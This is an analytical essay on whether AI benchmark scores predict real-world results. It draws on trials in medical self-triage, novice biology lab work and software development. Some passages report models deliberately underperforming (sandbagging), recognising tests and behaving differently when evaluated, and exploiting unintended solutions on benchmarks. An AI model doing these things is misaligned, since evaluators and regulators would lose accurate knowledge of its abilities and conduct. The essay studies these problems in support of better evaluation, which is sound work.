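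AISI ran a game to test ten methods for detecting models that underperform on purpose. A separate team prepared the models, only some of which did this. The testers couldn't reliably tell those models from the others. A little extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The training did give a better estimate of what each model could do, which is often what a regulator needs.

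### What the remedies can and cannot do

Keeping test items private is the oldest remedy. Notes from the Circus recalls that the US standards agency NIST kept a secret speech-recognition test, which participants ran once a year and then returned. Privacy works against memorisation, as the fresh versions of GSM8K showed, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. GPT-5.4 usually classified tasks from GDPval, a set of professional assignments that experts wrote privately, as coming from a test, even though it also classified their purpose as practical. A secret benchmark with tests as bad as SWE-bench's could also mislead people for years. Outside engineers could find SWE-bench's flaws because its tasks were public.

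Evaluators can deal with cheating and faulty grading by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A better search for unintended solutions found three more, and Anthropic lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A version that used several agents had 11 such solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those 11 problems again, the system still solved eight, so marking every suspect run as a failure would have understated its ability.

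The corrections were tiny in that case, but readers could know this only because someone had checked the transcripts. Checking is slow, so AISI uses a language model to screen its transcripts, but warns that the screen misses some cheating. Transcripts are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

More realistic tasks should make a test harder to recognise. The best evidence for them comes from OpenAI, which built tests from incidents in which its own long-running agents had misbehaved. When a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI was judging its own product and gives no figures, but comparing test results with behaviour in real use is the right check. OpenAI also warns that a setting one generation of models takes for real may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognise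 even replayed real conversations as tests if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results. An agent that AISI placed in a sealed test environment identified the institute by name.

If evaluators can't prevent a model from recognising tests, they can measure how often it does and report how much this changes its behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the runs in which it recognises a test and in 80% of the others. If it recognises 60% of test runs, its score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real sessions, its expected rate of good behaviour in real use is 81.5%. This calculation assumes that recognition causes the difference. It would be wrong if, for instance, the situations that are easiest to recognise are also the easiest to behave well in.

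An experiment like peralice's avoids that problem by changing only what the model is told, but the wording needs care. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that produces a special marker as a sign that it is aware of being evaluated. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but saying that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model.

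Developers have so far published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this changes the models' behaviour. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 report gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. A reader who learns that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of conversations can't tell whether the model would behave worse without it, as Opus 4.6 did, or better, as OpenAI's six models did in real use.

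## Do scores predict results outside the test?

OpenAI was checking criterion validity when it compared six models' test results with their behaviour in real programming sessions. Most evidence of this kind comes from researchers who didn't make the benchmark.

Researchers use two kinds of study to find out whether benchmark scores predict results outside the test. In a correlational study, they record many models' benchmark scores and some later result, such as the share of each model's repairs that customers accept, and calculate how closely the two are related. This can show that better scores go with better results, but all the models might still be too weak to be worth using. In a trial, they let a randomly chosen half of a large group of people work with an AI system and compare what the two halves achieve. This shows how much difference the system makes, but a trial usually covers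 only a few systems, so it can't show whether a higher score would have meant a bigger difference.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a correlational study of common-sense tests, examines whether models that do well on these tests also do well on other tasks that need the same skill, and whether the scores improve predictions based on general capability. The results varied by test, with False Beliefs and TRIP giving the strongest and most consistent predictions. The study also compared several benchmarks with versions that other researchers had revised to fix known flaws. The revised versions ranked the models in much the same order and hardly predicted better, so removing bad items doesn't guarantee a more useful score. However, the outcomes in this study were themselves tasks set for models, which differ from customers' actual use of them.

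### A strong correlation that fails among rivals

Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with some outcome across all the models of the past five years. If we put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, then

outcome = 0.8 × score + error

The error must have a standard deviation of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Now take only the current leaders, and suppose that their scores have a fifth of the spread. The part of the outcome that follows the score shrinks to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the error stays at 0.6. Among the leaders, the correlation is

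r = 0.16 / √(0.16² + 0.6²) = 0.26

Statisticians call this range restriction. If scores and errors follow a bell curve, and two models are picked at random from the whole five years, the higher-scoring one has the better outcome about 80% of the time. If both are picked from among the leaders, that falls to 58%. The benchmark can therefore track progress over years and still be only slightly better than chance for choosing between current rivals.

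Employers have the same difficulty, because they see the job performance only of the applicants they hired. In the dispute about general intelligence, Sackett and colleagues thought earlier researchers had overcorrected, mainly when adjusting for this missing data.

A weak correlation is also much harder to detect than a strong one. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about ten models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.8, and about 115 to detect one of 0.26. Nobody could run a trial with patients or programmers for each of 115 leading models, even if there were that many. Release dates might also partly explain the correlation of 0.8, just as they might partly explain the correlations between benchmarks.

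### Patients who consult a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three models or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

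The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and they searched the conversations for relevant conditions:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

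People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Users of the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

Part of the loss shown in the table occurred before the users had to decide anything. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

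Users also missed relevant conditions when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap for conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any one of the listed conditions matched. Participants listed 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that lists four has more chances of a match. The question about care allowed only one answer, and the gap there was much smaller, with the models averaging 56.3%, about 12 points higher than their users.

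Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right. Across scenarios, the MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This is weaker evidence than the gap itself, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 16 points. The study also included only three models, too few to show whether models that score higher on MedQA help patients more.

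The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results were only weakly related to real users' results for the level of care, and unrelated for conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. The angry travellers that Saxon and colleagues want language models to play may be unrealistic in the same way.

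In this trial, the factor missing from the benchmark was clearly the user. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether that will help real users. A model that asks about missing symptoms might recover much of what was lost in the conversations, but it would take another trial to find out.

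### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. By mid-2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such models also helped people do laboratory work.

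The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

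Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the comparison is very weak evidence of whether models help. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

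The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If novices succeed at a task 20% of the time with the internet alone, the best estimate with language models is 28%, with an interval from 15% to 52%. So the language models may have made novices somewhat less successful, helped them moderately, or more than doubled their success rate. A tenfold increase is very unlikely for mid-2025 models and typical novices, but the trial doesn't show that the models gave no help.

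Records of partial progress suggest that the models helped somewhat. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without them.

The trial only partly supports the idea that physical skill explains the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet novices did much better at this than the researchers had expected, and the models seemed to help most here. The success rate was 68.8% with the models and 55.3% without them (p = 0.059). The models were less helpful for assembling DNA because they often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices often can't spot such errors, though an expert might have. A written test could in principle catch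 them, since they are errors of knowledge and planning. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they also needed to see how the work is done.

Hong and colleagues note that newer systems with specialised training in biology make fewer errors with sequences, so the gap may have narrowed since. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because the average novice in a trial may be far less dangerous than a determined person who knows how to use a model effectively. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success among these participants.

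### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI tools in software development. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 real tasks. The programmers predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

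The benchmark probably leaves out the programmer's own knowledge here. Someone who has known a project for years can make many changes quickly and see at once when a suggestion doesn't fit, so an AI tool has less to add and its mistakes waste time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to cut the original group's time by 18% (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the cut was 4% (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit.

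The trial had problems because programmers had come to like the AI tools. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR was also paying $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

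A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 80% on another 40, all of equal length. The true average saving is 38%, but if programmers hold back half of the 40 tasks, the trial finds only 27.5%. The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate this effect in METR's data. It gives an overall speed-up of 6% as measured and about 20% after adjustment, using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high.

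Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running a trial, but people can misjudge the effect. The programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

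### Code that passes the tests but fails review

METR (2026) studied one thing SWE-bench Verified leaves out, review by a human. Four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by five models and, for comparison, 47 of the original human repairs, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, all of which the projects had already accepted.

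METR divided each model's approval rate by that 68%, so a model whose repairs pass both the tests and the review on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Many of the rejected repairs failed unstated standards that no test had checked, because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. But reviewers also rejected repairs that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, and better tests could have caught those errors.

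The study also gives a real example of range restriction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, passed the tests on 30 of 95 tasks. Three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 60, 61 and 63. The higher scores reflect real progress, and the reviewers' approval rates rose as well. But the three newer models scored almost the same, even though METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

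It is unclear whether newer models are closing the gap. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests they are. Across all five models, however, approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

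### Two years inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.) Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active programmer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

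Not all of that came from AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. The tools were not assigned at random, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

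The increase was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on projects they had known for years. It also suggests that a single figure for how much AI helps programmers would mislead many companies.

Such records don't show which benchmark scores matter. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and reviewers had described two of them as major advances in programming. He et al. couldn't isolate the effect of any of them, because each release coincided with a steep rise in how much people used the tools. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

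The number of pull requests per reviewer at the company also doubled, an added workload that no test of finished code measures. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, as automated review took over much of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At He's company, the share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, may take years to appear.

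### When tests understate a system

So far, benchmark scores have mostly overestimated how well models perform outside the test, but they can also underestimate it. In METR's review study, each model had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

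Automatic tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench. METR's reviewers examined repairs that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid repair for only one task. Because the sample is so small, the true share of such tasks with a valid repair could be as high as about 19%.

Timing one task at a time also misses the other work a programmer can do while an agent runs. If an agent takes two hours on a job that would take the programmer two hours, the measured time shows no saving, but the programmer may have spent most of that time on something else. Some participants in METR's second trial worked this way and had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

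Practice matters too. At He's company, output rose by about 12% when a programmer started using AI, and then kept growing with use. One analysis found that it had doubled after nine months. Part of this growth may be reverse causation, since productive people have more occasions to use the tools, but a trial that lasts a few days could still miss much of the benefit. Managers had the largest increase, 86%, probably because many of them had written little code before. A benchmark that compares AI with expert programmers doesn't measure gains like that.

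### Whether only outcomes should count

Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public deployment in healthcare, and their results strongly support this. Such testing is clearly right for a single product that many people will rely on for years. But ignoring benchmarks because of these gaps and trusting only trials has serious problems as a general rule for judging AI models.

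Trial results arrive late. The medical trial appeared about 16 months after its last participant had finished, and the biology trial about six months after. By then, developers had released several better models. The resources required also vary widely. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, less than £3,000 in total, while participants in the biology trial spent more than 22,000 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Trials of popular tools may also become harder to run, as METR found, because people who depend on a tool don't want to be in the group without it.

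The outcomes in these studies are proxies too. The participants in the medical trial weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache may behave differently from someone reading about one. METR's trials measured time, but some programmers said that the quality of their work also differed with and without AI. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests was an explicit target, so it was exposed to Goodhart's law. The researchers looked for signs of gaming and found little. For instance, the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting up work to inflate the count would have made it smaller. But they acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes. Spending per pull request on the main AI tool had risen more than tenfold over nine months.

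Even a correct count of the output can overstate the benefit. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. It treats the implied saving as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. A programmer who uses AI to write a tool in one hour instead of 20 hasn't saved 19 hours if she would never have written it without AI.

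Regulators sometimes have to act before they can see outcomes, such as when a model might help someone make a weapon. Even a harmless substitute, such as Hong's trial, takes months. An alarming score on a written test is therefore a good reason for precautions in the meantime, although it doesn't show how large the danger is.

Trials can also improve cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues have 2,400 answers from real people, most with a recorded conversation. A developer could use half of these to build simulated patients that leave out symptoms and misjudge advice as real people do, and the other half to check whether the simulations predict real results. If they did, the developer could use them to test every new model and run trials with people only on the few models it plans to release. It would still have to repeat the check periodically, because people's habits with AI change along with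 the models.

A company can't replace that check by subtracting METR's 24-point gap from a new model's score, because the gap is an average over five models from 2024 and 2025. Subtracting it would underrate a model that writes tidier code than those five and overrate one trained only to pass tests.
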